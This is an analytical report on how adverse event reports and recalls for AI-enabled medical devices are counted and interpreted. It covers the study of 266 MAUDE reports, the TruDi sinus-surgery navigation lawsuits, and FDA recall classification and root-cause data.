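The team that found 266 reports on 25 devices also read each report and classified what had happened. Its 2023 study was the first systematic examination of how AI-enabled devices fail in use, and later reviews still rely on it. *From model failure to system harm*, published in September 2026, takes its harm percentages from these reports, although the search that found them ended in October 2021.

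Two researchers classified every report separately and then agreed on a classification, with help from a third researcher or a clinician in difficult cases. They recorded the most serious consequence each report described and one main cause, relying largely on what the reporter had written to identify the cause. Manufacturers filed nine in ten of the reports, so the results mostly reflect manufacturers' explanations, which the researchers could not check.

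### Mostly broken machines

| Main problem | Reports | Share of 266 |
|---|---|---|
| The device failed to capture data | 203 | 76% |
| The device captured faulty data | 15 | 6% |
| An algorithm produced a wrong result | 25 | 9% |
| Another software fault | 4 | 2% |
| A user made an error in operating the device | 11 | 4% |
| Someone used the device against its instructions | 7 | 3% |

These counts come from the study's text and add up to 265, one short of the total.

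The first two rows make up 82 percent of the reports. The researchers call them problems with data acquisition, and in most cases a machine had broken down, rather than produced blurred scans or missing values. Scanner arms moved without a command, parts overheated or came off, and scans stopped halfway. A machine learning model that processes the images would have had no images to process.

In 15 reports, the device captured data, but with errors. Images had artifacts or missing edges, or barely showed a known lesion. A model can easily produce a wrong result from such an image. The reports tend to describe the repair (a recalibration, a new part, a restart) without identifying a specific cause.

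The 25 algorithm errors are closest to what most people would call an AI failure. They include misread heart rhythms, wrong measurements of the urine in a bladder, insulin doses higher than expected, and a contraceptive app's wrong prediction of ovulation. Even in these cases, the faulty algorithm may not have used machine learning, because a device typically runs several algorithms and only a few of them do.

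The search also covered stroke-alert programs but returned no reports about them. The FDA wrote to doctors the following year because it was worried about misuse of these programs.

### The effect of one product

One model of mammography machine accounts for 184 of the 266 reports, or 69 percent. Another 28 reports involve two patient monitors, 16 involve four devices that record the heart's electrical activity, and 13 involve three radiotherapy planning programs. The remaining 25 involve 15 other devices.

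The study found that only 9 percent of reports involved algorithm errors, but the share may be higher outside mammography. The study's text places all 184 mammography reports among the failures to capture data. If that is right, all 25 algorithm errors were among the other 82 reports, making up about 30 percent of them.

Placing all 25 reports among the other devices can't be exactly right. In one mammography report, someone entered incorrect data, which led a doctor to put biopsy markers in the wrong place, and that sounds like a user's error. Still, none of the study's examples of algorithm errors clearly concerns mammography. If as many as five of the 25 reports involved the mammography machine, the share among the other devices would be 24 percent.

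The 9 and 30 percent figures don't measure how often algorithms fail. The 9 percent figure depends heavily on how often one machine broke down, how many hospitals used it and how diligently its manufacturer filed reports. The 30 percent figure is based on 82 reports about 24 very different products.

### What happened to patients

Of the 266 reports, 43 (16 percent) described harm. Another 175 described a hazard that could have hurt someone in different circumstances. In 11 near misses, a user stepped in before the problem could do harm, for example after noticing that a program had calculated an overdose of insulin or radiation. Five reports were complaints. The remaining 32 described either disrupted care or no consequences. The study's results section lists eight reports of disrupted care and 24 with no consequences, but the percentages in its abstract are reversed.

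Much of the harm was fairly minor. In 23 of the 43 reports of harm, patients received extra X-rays, mostly because staff had to repeat a scan. The mammography machine accounted for 19 of these 23 reports and 26 of the 43. In three of its other seven reports, the machine's moving arm struck a patient. Excluding this machine, 17 of the remaining 82 reports (21 percent) describe harm.

Two reports involved deaths. In one, an ultrasound scan failed to show that a patient's heart valve was leaking badly. The user had chosen custom imaging settings instead of the manufacturer's. Treatment came late, and how much the delay contributed to the death is unknown.

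The other was an anonymous report about insulin dosing software. The reporter thought that the program lowered blood sugar too aggressively, and linked this to several bad outcomes, including one death. The report contained no details of specific events, and the manufacturer could not confirm them. In MAUDE its event type is "other" rather than "death", so a search for deaths would miss it.

The number of reports can also differ from the number of patients. One radiotherapy report covers seven people who received more radiation than their doctors intended.

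### Why use problems look more dangerous

Only 18 reports were about problems with how someone used a device, but 10 of them (56 percent) described harm. Of the 248 reports about problems with the device itself, 33 (13 percent) described harm. Reports of use problems were therefore 4.2 times as likely to involve harm (95 percent confidence interval, 2.5 to 7).

The mammography machine does not explain this difference. Judging by the study's descriptions, 25 of the machine's 26 reports of harm involved device problems, and the one about biopsy markers involved a use problem. If all its reports without harm also involved device problems, removing the machine leaves harm in 9 of 17 use problems (53 percent) and 8 of 65 device problems (12 percent), a ratio of 4.3.

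The reporting rules may explain much of it. Manufacturers must report some malfunctions that hurt nobody, but a user's harmless misunderstanding is not a malfunction, so it will usually reach MAUDE only if someone reports it voluntarily. Suppose a thousand people misinterpret a heart monitor and one of them is seriously hurt. That case is the most likely to produce a report, so misuse will look very dangerous in the database. The ratio of 4.2 describes only filed reports, and the risk per misuse could be much lower.

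### Heart monitors, insulin and radiotherapy

Five of the use problems involved an over-the-counter heart monitor. It records an electrocardiogram, a trace of the heart's electrical activity, and checks it for several abnormal rhythms. All five users were having a heart attack when the device displayed "normal sinus rhythm", meaning the heart is beating in its usual regular pattern.

The device may have been correct each time, because the heartbeat can stay regular during a heart attack, even as a blockage cuts off blood to part of the heart muscle. The monitor cannot detect heart attacks, and its labeling includes this warning. But someone with chest pain who sees the word "normal" may conclude that nothing is wrong. One user, who had a completely blocked artery, put off going to the hospital because of the result. Another may have delayed, two did not, and it is unclear from the fifth report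 whether the user did.

The manufacturer attributed these events to user error. That is fair if the only question is whether people followed the instructions, but it gives the company little reason to change what the screen displays.

False alarms can also cause harm. Another consumer device wrongly indicated atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm), and the user had a panic attack.

The five reports on insulin dosing programs describe several kinds of problem. In one, a user gave the recommended insulin but not the carbohydrate recommended with it, and the patient's blood sugar fell too low. In another, an ordinary software bug caused the program to misstate a patient's total daily insulin.

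Radiotherapy planning programs help determine where a patient will receive radiation and how much. During the COVID-19 pandemic, one user working from home on a small laptop moved the target area with an accidental click. The reviewer did not notice, and the patient's first treatment went to the wrong place. In another case, a manual override made the program model the patient's body as water, which led to a 10 percent overdose. The seven patients in the single report received too much radiation because someone defined a calibration curve incorrectly.

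In all three cases the program seems to have calculated correctly from wrong information. Testing the algorithm on stored cases with correct inputs would not have revealed the problem, but a warning about an unusual change might have prevented the harm. One manufacturer of radiotherapy software wrote in two reports that its product had worked as designed, but that the company would consider making the product easier to use.

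### A larger count with other products in the lead

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* covers 943 reports from a longer period, 2010 to 2023. The search included 823 devices, many of which had no reports. Reporters classified 857 of the events (91 percent) as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths. Malfunctions made up 77 percent of the events reported for devices without AI.

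Both deaths involved users of DarioHealth's blood glucose meter. In one case, the user's spouse said the death was unrelated to the meter. In the other, the user had many health problems, and nothing suggested that the meter had contributed. The two deaths that the database lists for AI-enabled devices therefore probably had nothing to do with the devices. A death can also be recorded under another category, as the anonymous report about insulin software shows.

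The same meter accounts for 275 of the 943 reports, including half of the injuries. Users complained mainly of incorrect readings, but many of the malfunction reports turned out to describe user mistakes, such as using an expired test strip. The manufacturer often could not investigate because the user did not reply or refused to help.

A bioMérieux system that identifies microbes in patient samples accounts for another 319 reports. Most describe a misidentified microbe, and the cause often appears to be gaps in the reference profiles that the system compares samples with. Such an error could be life-threatening, but it is hard to tell from the reports how serious these cases were.

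High counts do not prove that either product is poor, because the manufacturers may report more diligently than others and nobody knows how often people used the products. A low count can be just as misleading. The study found only two reports on a remote patient monitoring platform, but in both the platform had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

In the study's table, the four product codes with the most reports have 319, 275, 101 and 81, for a total of 776 of the 943 reports on AI-enabled devices, or 82 percent. Each code covers at least one device, so no four devices can account for more than that. This contradicts the study's statement that fewer than five devices account for more than 98 percent of the reports, compared with about 85 percent for devices without AI. Reaching 98 percent takes 12 codes. By the table's figures, reports on AI-enabled devices are no more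 concentrated than those on other devices.

The reports on AI-enabled devices also had more gaps. The field for whether the reporter was a health professional was blank in 73 percent of them, compared with 43 percent for devices in general. The event date was missing from 32 percent, compared with 22 percent. None of the 943 reports gave the event's location, though it was also missing from 90 percent of reports on all devices. Without the location, researchers cannot tell whether a program's errors cluster in certain hospitals, which is one of the more useful things to know about a model that depends on local scanners and patients.

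### Later counts

The study of the 691 devices on the FDA's 2023 list found 489 adverse event reports by November 2024. The reports involved 36 of the devices and described 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death.

The largest total comes from a Reuters investigation, which Tuoi Tre News carried as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). Reuters found at least 1,401 reports, filed from 2021 to October 2025, on devices on the FDA's list. At least 115 of the reports (8 percent) mention problems with software, algorithms or programming. One alleges that Sonio Detect, a prenatal ultrasound program, mislabeled parts of the fetus. It mentions no harm to anyone, and the program's owner, Samsung Medison, said the report does not indicate a safety issue.

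The 8 percent figure measures something different from the 9 percent figure for algorithm errors in the 266 reports, though the two are close. The 8 percent includes any mention of software, even of ordinary bugs, and would leave out a wrong result if the reporter described it without mentioning software.

Ren and colleagues counted devices instead of reports, so a product with hundreds of reports counts only once. Of their 903 devices, 38 had software problems, 31 had problems of use, and only 18 had mechanical problems, even though mechanical problems dominate the 266 reports. For 18 devices, at least one record had too little information to classify the problem. These counts suggest that software and use problems are spread across many products, while most mechanical failures come from one.

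### Why the totals disagree

| Source | Period of reports | Devices searched for | Reports found | Devices with a report | How the search worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study of 266 reports | 2015 to October 2021 | 508 | 266 | 25 | Submission number, names and a search by hand, then a check for machine learning |
| *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* | 2010 to 2023 | 823 | 943 | Not stated (20 product codes) | FDA 510(k) files and a commercial database |
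| Study of 691 devices | Up to November 2024 | 691 | 489 | 36 | Submission number |
| Ren and colleagues | Up to August 2024 | 903 | Not stated | 52 | Names of manufacturer and device |
| Reuters, in Tuoi Tre News | 2021 to October 2025 | 1,357 | At least 1,401 | Dozens | Devices on the FDA's list |

The studies differ most in which products they count as AI-enabled. The analysis of 266 reports excluded many others on blood glucose meters because nothing in the FDA's documents showed that the meters used machine learning, although a separate program might analyze their readings. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* includes a meter, which accounts for 29 percent of its reports.

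At least some of the mammography machine's 184 reports are missing from the study's 943, because only two product codes in the study have that many reports, and those belong to the microbe system and the glucose meter. The study covered only devices with 510(k) clearance, so it may have left the machine out because the machine was authorized through another route.

Using the FDA's list does not fully solve the problem. Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026) write in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* that the FDA's threshold for calling a device AI-enabled is unclear. They checked the documents for some devices on the list and doubted that all of them belonged there. They also note that in many countries manufacturers decide whether to describe a product as AI, and may use the label to attract customers or investors.

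The search method also affects which reports are found. A search by submission number misses the many reports that omit the number. A search by product name finds more, but it can include reports from before the product contained any AI. TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, had been on sale for about three years before its maker added machine learning, and by then the FDA already had eight reports on it. The analysis of the 266 reports guarded against this problem by checking event dates.

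Even for the same kind of product, studies can find very different numbers of reports. For software that estimates blood flow in the coronary arteries from CT scans, one study found two reports and another found 101. The second study covers a period that starts five years earlier and ends about two years later, which may explain part of the difference.

The rise from 266 reports to at least 1,401 does not show that AI-enabled devices have become less safe, because the later search covered more than twice as many devices, in years when hospitals had more of them in use. Some reports may also describe the same incident, since the FDA sometimes receives several about one event.

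The studies' figures are more consistent for malfunctions, which make up 89 to 94 percent of the reports in the three studies that give event types. They are also more consistent for the share of devices with any report, which is about one in twenty (25 of 508, 36 of 691 and 52 of 903). The other devices may be safe or hardly used, or their failures may have gone unreported.

A comparison across countries could help show how much depends on the FDA's system. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* (Kale, Dattani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a plan to collect reports from the United States and Australia, along with British field safety notices. The team expected to find few reports of indirect harm and planned to finish by August 2024. In February 2026, Ong and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, still cited only the plan.

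Ong and colleagues also explain why the work is slow. They had to design a separate search for each country's database, screen the results for AI by hand, and analyze a sample because there were too many reports to read. They tried automated language processing, but it was not accurate enough. Wang and Magrabi's *Applying large language models to AI safety* explores whether newer language models can find the small number of reports about AI-enabled devices among the millions that the FDA receives.

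## Whether the model caused a reported event

Even when a report clearly concerns an AI-enabled device, the machine learning may have had nothing to do with the event. Attributing the event to the model requires evidence that the device was in use, that it contributed to the harm, and that the model itself contributed. A MAUDE report can often show that the device was in use, but it rarely shows whether the device or its model contributed to the harm.

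In the stroke example, the program analyzed the scan but sent no alert, and treatment started late. Whether the program contributed to the delay depends on the alternative used for comparison. If the program had flagged the scan, the patient would have been treated sooner. If the hospital had never bought the program, the scan would have waited in the same queue, perhaps for slightly less time, because the program moves the scans it flags, including false alarms, ahead of the rest. The patient's family and the manufacturer could therefore agree on the facts and still disagree about whether the program did harm.

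Even if the device contributed to the event, the model is only one possible cause. The hospital's network may have failed to send the whole scan, or the alert may have gone to a phone that was switched off. *From model failure to system harm* notes that passive reports rarely distinguish the effect of the AI from the effects of the hardware, data transfer, workflow and users around it.

A model may also have contributed to an error that a report attributes to the user. The same review cites a randomized study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations did not significantly help the clinicians avoid following the bad advice. A manufacturer could truthfully describe such a mistake as a doctor's error, even though the doctor might not have made it without the program.

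### How many reports allow a judgment

Handley, Krevat and colleagues reviewed 429 reports on AI-enabled devices for *Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated with FDA Medical Device Reports* (npj Digital Medicine, 2024). They considered 108 (25.2 percent) potentially related to AI and 173 (40.3 percent) unlikely to be. The remaining 148 (34.5 percent) contained too little information to judge the role of AI.

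AI could have caused anywhere from almost none of the events to 60 percent of them, so the 25 percent figure does not mean that it caused a quarter. Some of the 108 reports may turn out to have another cause, and any number of the 148 could involve AI. The 60 percent limit assumes that the team was right about all the reports it considered unlikely to involve AI.

The study of 266 reports assigned a main cause to nearly every report and found algorithm errors in 9 percent. Its percentages are not directly comparable with those of Handley and colleagues because the two studies asked different questions. But the large number of reports that Handley and colleagues found undecidable is a reason to treat any neat breakdown of causes with caution.

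### Missing and misleading entries

Much of the missing information is basic. None of the 943 reports in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* gives the event's location, and many omit its date. The reporter's occupation is missing from 30 percent, compared with 12.7 percent for devices overall.

These gaps make it harder to check whether the model caused the event. Without the date, for example, it is hard to tell which software version was running. The reporter's occupation matters because a cardiologist who describes a wrong result is less likely than a member of the public to have misread the screen.

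Most of the reports concern the microbe system and the glucose meter, so the gaps may reflect the habits of two companies more than anything about AI.

The event type can also mislead. According to the same study, a report belongs in the death category only if the reporter believes that the device caused or may have caused the death. Yet neither of the two reports in that category, both about the glucose meter, attributes the death to the device. The study distinguishes between a death while using a device, a death due to the device, and a death due to its AI, but the database has one label for all three.

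### TruDi before and after machine learning

Ear, nose and throat surgeons use the TruDi Navigation System to see where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to TruDi, which had been on sale for about three years. Until then, the FDA had received seven reports of TruDi malfunctions and one report of an injury.

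Since the change, the FDA has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, according to the Reuters investigation that Tuoi Tre News carried. The reports, all unconfirmed, describe injuries to at least 10 people between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of these cases, the system allegedly misinformed surgeons about the position of their instruments. Cerebrospinal fluid reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two patients reportedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

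Both stroke patients sued in Texas after a sinuplasty, in which a surgeon inflates a small balloon to widen the opening of a sinus. Erin Ralph, who had her operation in June 2022, alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" her surgeon. Donna Fernihough, who had hers in May 2023, alleges that Acclarent knew or should have known that the AI made the system less reliable. She also claims that the company aimed for only 80 percent accuracy in some of the new technology and ignored a warning from the surgeon about unresolved problems. Reuters could not verify these claims, and a court order protects the material that supports them.

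Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the FDA reports show only that a TruDi system was in use during an operation in which an adverse event took place. It also says no credible evidence connects the system or its AI to any injury.

Integra is right about the limits of the reports. But the absence of a stated cause is weak evidence that the system was safe, because the reports often lack the details that would reveal a faulty model. The two lawsuits add little independent evidence, since the same surgeon performed both operations. The surgeon was also a paid consultant to Acclarent, which may complicate any testimony about the system.

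### What the count can and cannot suggest

Reports about TruDi rose from eight in about three years to a hundred in about four, which is an increase from fewer than three a year to 25, or roughly ninefold. This is not enough to conclude that the AI made TruDi more dangerous, because the number of operations may also have grown, and the public records do not include it. New products often start with few customers. If surgeons used TruDi three times as often after the AI was added, and each problem was three times as likely to lead to a report, the number of reports per year would rise ninefold with no change in safety.

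Reporting may have changed for several reasons. In September 2023, Acclarent sent customers a notice about a software fault and asked them to report any problems with the affected products. The lawsuits may have made surgeons more alert to errors, and the new owner may have had different reporting habits. The Reuters article cannot have raised the count, because it appeared in February 2026, after the count ended.

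Injury counts should depend less on reporting habits, since manufacturers and hospitals are legally required to report serious injuries. Reported injuries rose from one to at least 10, but such small numbers are unreliable. If surgeons used the system twice as often each year after the change and the risk per operation stayed the same, 10 or more of 11 injuries would still fall in the later period about 15 percent of the time.

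The proportion of reports that describe an injury hardly changed, from one in eight to about one in ten. This does not suggest that failures became more dangerous, but eight early reports are too few to rule it out.

It also matters which function the surgeon was using. Surgical Robotics Technology's *Acclarent Launches First AI-Powered ENT Navigation Technology* says the new software had two features, TruSeg and TruPath, that used machine learning for planning and navigation. In a LinkedIn post, Acclarent said TruPath shows the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. The software also uses machine learning to identify parts of the patient's anatomy.

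Most of the reported injuries allegedly involved errors in the instruments' position, but neither description mentions TruDi using machine learning to track instruments. This makes the AI a less likely cause but doesn't rule it out. If a model marked the edge of an artery in the wrong place, a surgeon could see the instrument's true position on the screen and still believe it was a safe distance from the artery.

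TruDi could show an instrument in the wrong position for a reason that may have nothing to do with AI. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) covers the fault in Acclarent's September notice. When surgeons used certain curettes (scraping instruments) with software version 2.3.1, the screen showed the tip in the wrong place. The entry lists cerebrospinal fluid leaks and damage to the base of the skull as possible harms, and both appear in the reports.

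The FDA listed the cause of the recall as "Software Design Change", and the entry does not mention machine learning. It cites a clearance number from 2019, two years before Acclarent announced the AI. But a design change could in principle include a learned component, so the entry does not show whether machine learning was involved. The recall also does not explain the two strokes, because it concerns curettes and the plaintiffs' accounts concern balloons.

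A ninefold rise in reports after a known software change is a good reason to investigate, even without the number of operations. Researchers could easily compare reports on TruDi with those on other navigation systems under the same product code over the same years. If reports on the other systems rose as sharply, the likely cause would be more surgery or more reporting. If only TruDi's reports rose, TruDi would need further investigation, but the cause could still be its growing sales or another change to the product. To isolate the AI's effect, researchers would need to compare similar operations with the learned features on and off.

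### The state of the lawsuits

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over evidence that never reaches MAUDE. Ralph tried to get such evidence before deciding whether to sue Acclarent. *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (Walker, 2024), a Texas appeals court opinion, describes three explanations he wanted to investigate. The surgeon might have been negligent, the doctor monitoring the patient's nerves might have misread or failed to pass on information, or the device might have been defective, particularly because of its AI.

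A trial court ordered Acclarent to testify and produce documents, but the appeals court overruled it in June 2024. Justice Walker wrote that Ralph had not shown why the benefit of questioning Acclarent before a lawsuit outweighed the burden on the company. The procedural ruling did not decide whether TruDi was defective.

The early evidence described in the opinion also resolved little. Ralph's lawyer said the surgeon's records gave no sign that the surgeon was aware of being near the carotid artery, and that the monitoring company's representative had indicated that everything seemed to be working. Either a misleading screen or a surgical error could explain why the surgeon was unaware.

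Ralph later sued Acclarent and other defendants in a Dallas County court, while Fernihough's case is in federal court in Fort Worth. Both suits were ongoing in February 2026. That month, a federal judge in Fort Worth urged the parties in a suit over AI-guided surgery tools, apparently Fernihough's, to resolve an evidence dispute themselves, according to Law360's *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns* (2026).

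### Two cases in which the manufacturer gave a cause

HeartFlow's software estimates blood flow in the coronary arteries from a CT scan. In January 2019, a hospital patient's HeartFlow analysis came back negative. The patient later had serious chest pain, and another scan showed that the result had been a false negative. Doctors urgently referred the patient for cardiac catheterization, a procedure in which they guide a thin tube to the heart. The report classified the event as an injury. HeartFlow investigated and concluded that a human analyst, not the software, had made the mistake.

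*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* argues that "injury" is the wrong label for this HeartFlow event because the device did not cause the harm. That is debatable, since FDA rules allow for user error as a factor in a reportable event, and the patient did receive a wrong result from a HeartFlow analysis. The label reasonably describes what happened to the patient, but it does not show whether the software failed.

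The study recommends that independent investigators examine deaths and serious injuries before anyone files a report. That would make the records more accurate, but it would delay warnings about dangerous devices. Investigating after the first report would avoid the delay, and manufacturers can already add their findings in a follow-up report.

The second case involves Medtronic's heart monitors, some of which doctors implant to record heart rhythm over a long period. At least 16 reports claim that Medtronic's AI-assisted monitors failed to recognize abnormal rhythms or pauses, according to the Reuters investigation. None mentions an injury. Medtronic says its AI greatly reduces false alerts while keeping true ones, but it also warns in its product literature that the AI can misclassify real abnormal rhythms and pauses.

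Medtronic told the FDA that "user confusion" had caused some of the incidents. After reviewing all 16, it told Reuters that the device had missed only one abnormal rhythm and that some of the other incidents came from problems with displaying data. A display problem could have made the monitor contribute to an event even if its AI worked correctly.

Someone with only the claims in these reports might reasonably classify all 16 as potentially related to AI. Medtronic says the AI missed at most one rhythm, but outsiders cannot check this because the company declined to explain fully what went wrong in each incident. HeartFlow's explanation also comes from its own investigation, and both companies have an interest in clearing their software.

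### What an investigator would need

Hospitals have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where staff review what went wrong in a patient's care without assigning blame. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar review for AI. Clinicians would record the tool's input and output, what a safe output would have been, and what they did next. Investigators would then add technical details, such as the model version and the audit logs (automatic records of what the system and its users did). If the logs are missing, the review should record that as a limitation and, where relevant, as a weakness for the hospital to fix.

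The proposal has been tested on only five illustrative cases. Two clinicians classified each case by what triggered the failure, how it arose, how it affected care and what to do about it, and they agreed on all 20 classifications. But the reviewers' initials match those of two of the paper's authors, and the cases came with the full prompts and outputs. Reviewers of real incidents will often have much less information, so they will probably agree less often.

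The most useful records for the stroke example would be these:

| Record | What it would help establish |
|---|---|
| Software version | Whether the hospital was running a version with a known fault |
| Input | Whether the program received the whole scan, and whether the image was clear |
| Output | Whether the model detected the blockage |
| User's action | Whether a doctor took the lack of an alert as an all-clear |
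| Logs with times | Whether the program sent an alert, and when someone opened the scan |

MAUDE has no separate fields for the software version or the model's output, so the hospital and manufacturer would need to keep their own records of both. They would need to save them promptly, because an update can replace the version that was running. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 analysis in which 44.9 percent of FDA-authorized radiology AI devices had received software version updates.

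An investigator who has the original scan and the same version and settings can run the program again. A locked model should give the same output. If the program now flags the blockage, the model was probably not at fault, and the investigator should look at how the hospital sent the scan or how the program delivered the alert. If the program misses the blockage again on a complete, clear scan, the model made the error. The investigator can then use the logs and the doctor's account to work out how much of the delay followed from the missing alert.

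The FDA accepted some misses when it cleared the program, so even a repeated miss would not prove that the model had become worse.

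## What recalls show

In the stroke example, the FDA classified the manufacturer's software correction as a recall. A recall is firmer evidence of a fault than an adverse event report, because the manufacturer has accepted that something needs fixing. But the problem may be a battery, a label or an ordinary software bug, so a recall of an AI-enabled device may not involve its machine learning.

### How a recall starts

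Manufacturers start almost all recalls voluntarily. According to the FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)*, a company can correct or remove a product at any time, without waiting for the agency to review its plan. It must notify the FDA within 10 working days if it is acting to reduce a risk to health or to remedy a violation that may pose one, even if user error caused the problem. In rare cases, when a company fails to act on a dangerous device, the FDA can order a recall.

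FDA staff then consider whether anyone has already been hurt, which patients face the greatest risk, and how likely and how serious further harm would be. On that basis they assign the recall to one of three classes. Class I recalls are the most serious, which reverses the numbering for devices, where Class I carries the lowest risk.

*RecallRisk-BERT* (Atalay and Yigit-Sert, 2026) analyzed 54,165 recall records from 2002 to 2025 for all kinds of medical devices. Seven in eight were Class II.

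| Recall class | What the FDA expects from use of the product | Share of records |
|---|---|---|
| Class I | A reasonable probability of serious harm or death | 7.9% |
| Class II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm | 87.5% |
| Class III | Harm is unlikely | 4.6% |

The CARA and TruDi recalls were both Class II. Class III recalls may be more common than the table shows, because manufacturers only have to keep a record of them, not report them.

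The manufacturer tells its customers what to do and may have to check that they did it. Depending on the recall, it checks with all of them, a sample or none. The FDA closes the recall once it is satisfied that the manufacturer has made all reasonable efforts. The recall's public entry can appear weeks after the recall begins. The manufacturer of a heart pump began one recall on August 5, 2024, and the FDA posted it on September 4, according to *Class 2 Device Recall Impella CP Smart Assist* (FDA, 2024).

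### When a software fix counts as a recall

The FDA's *Distinguishing Medical Device Recalls from Medical Device Enhancements* (2014) defines a change to a product as a recall if it corrects a violation, such as a device not performing as the manufacturer claimed. If the device already performed as claimed and the change improves it, the change is an enhancement.

The guidance gives the example of a blood test sold as having 95 percent sensitivity. If the company finds two years later that sensitivity has fallen to 90 percent and modifies the test to bring it back to 95, the change is a recall. If sensitivity had stayed at 95 percent and the company had raised it to 98, the change would have been an enhancement. The same reasoning applies to software. Enlarging the display on an infusion pump because users asked for it is an enhancement, while changing the software because the pump fails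 to display what it should is a recall.

The stroke program's clearance file lists a sensitivity of 81.4 percent. If sensitivity fell to 70 percent in a new version and the manufacturer restored the old level, the FDA would probably consider the fix a recall. Retraining a sound model to reach 88 percent would be an enhancement, although the manufacturer might need a new clearance for it.

Drift is harder to classify. Suppose a hospital's patients differ from those in the manufacturer's test, and the unchanged program now finds 70 percent of their blockages. Under the guidance, a rise in the failure rate may suggest that a device is not performing as represented. The manufacturer could reply that it claimed 81.4 percent only for patients like those it tested. The guidance does not settle the matter, because none of its examples involves a learned model.

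The manufacturer initially decides whether a change is a recall or an enhancement. It does not have to report an enhancement, so if it mistakes a recall for one, there may be no public record of the fault.

Updates are far more common than recalls. According to *From model failure to system harm*, the 2026 life-cycle study by Li, Guo and colleagues found that 44.9 percent of radiology AI devices had received version updates. The study also linked recalls and adverse events to software defects. Ren and colleagues found recalls for 30 of 692 radiology devices (4.3 percent). The two studies covered different sets of devices, but the gap is wide enough to show that most updated devices had no recall. Many updates may only have added features, and the 44.9 percent figure does not measure how many corrected a fault that the manufacturer had decided was not a violation.

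### Who decides the cause

Each recall entry gives a root cause, which the FDA's database describes as the agency's own determination. But according to *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025), the analysis and conclusion come mainly from the manufacturer, and the FDA checks that the reasoning makes sense. The agency can change the listed cause until it closes the recall.

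Chen and colleagues counted the root causes of 162 recalls involving AI-enabled devices with 510(k) clearance, using an FDA list of 878 devices authorized from 1997 to March 2024. They compared these recalls with those of other 510(k) devices and with a set of software-related recalls.

| Root cause | AI-enabled devices (162 recalls) | Software-related devices (9,639 recalls) | Other 510(k) devices (43,100 recalls) |
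|---|---|---|---|
| Software design | 68 (42%) | 32% | 7% |
| Device design | 13 (8%) | 15% | 14% |
| Process design or control | 22 (14%) | 7% | 13% |
| Software changes | 7 (4%) | 3% | 0.7% |
| Still under investigation by the manufacturer | 37 (23%) | 6% | 9% |

Software design and device design together account for 81 of the 162 recalls, or 50 percent. (One of the study's tables gives their sum as 91, but the two counts add up to 81.) The true share could be higher, because manufacturers were still investigating the cause of 37 recalls. Among the other 125, the two categories account for 65 percent.

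The two design categories account for 47 percent of software-related recalls, which is close to their share for AI-enabled devices. We can learn little about AI from this similarity, because the researchers found software-related recalls partly by searching the root cause field for the word "software". Their comparison group was therefore bound to contain many software causes.

The categories are also too broad to identify a faulty model. None of the 42 in the study refers to training data, a learned model or drift. "Software design" could describe a model trained on too few older patients, or a viewer that displays an image upside down. Chen and colleagues attribute many of the recalls to hidden assumptions in algorithm design, such as diagnostic thresholds. They may be right in some cases, but they cannot show it from the root causes they counted, and they acknowledge that the FDA's database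 lacks detail on software faults.

### How many recalls involve the model

The study of the 691 devices on the FDA's 2023 list found 113 recalls of 40 devices and attributed 85 of them (75 percent of the recalls) to software. The reasons manufacturers give for recalls are more informative than the root causes. One product could show composite images flipped, which might lead a doctor to diagnose a problem on the wrong side of the body. Another could bring up a different patient's scan when a doctor compared two images. A third, apparently for planning radiotherapy, could underestimate the dose in part of the treated area.

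Any of these faults could seriously harm a patient, but all of them can occur without machine learning. A conventional program can get an image's orientation wrong or mix up patients' scans, and dose calculation often relies on ordinary physics. Testing the model's sensitivity on stored scans probably wouldn't have revealed any of these faults.

The study gives an example of a recall reason for each of the 40 devices. Only one reason clearly describes a program performing poorly at the sort of task a model usually does, with low sensitivity that could delay diagnosis and treatment. A few others might involve a model, including one device that gave incorrect measurements and another that used the wrong video frames for its estimates. Most of the rest concern problems such as lost data, slow starts, weak batteries and a cracked handle. Two devices were recalled because lubricating grease could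 leave marks on images of the head.

These descriptions are short, and some products had many recalls but only one or two listed reasons. The number of recalls that involve a learned model is therefore uncertain, but the examples suggest it is a small minority.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger figure, classifying 109 of 182 recalls (60 percent) as diagnostic or measurement errors. Another 44 involved a delay or loss of function, 14 physical hazards and 13 biochemical hazards. These categories describe a fault's possible effects, not its cause. A flipped image and a poorly trained model can both cause a diagnostic error, so the 60 percent is not an estimate of how often the model was at fault.

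### Four ways of counting recalls

The four main studies give different totals, partly because they count different things.

| Study | Devices covered | Devices with a recall | Recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study of 691 devices | 691, to July 2023 | 40 (5.8%) | 113 |
| Chen and colleagues | 878, to March 2024 | Not stated | 162 |
| Lee and colleagues | 950, to 2024 | 60 (6.3%) | 182 |
| Ren and colleagues | 903, to August 2024 | 43 (4.8%) | Not stated |

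One fault can produce several entries in the FDA's database. If a company finds the same bug in three of its scanners, the FDA can give each product its own recall number and group all three under a single event number. Lee and colleagues counted every pairing of a recall number with a device, so this bug would add at least three to their total of 182. Ren and colleagues counted only whether a device had ever been recalled.

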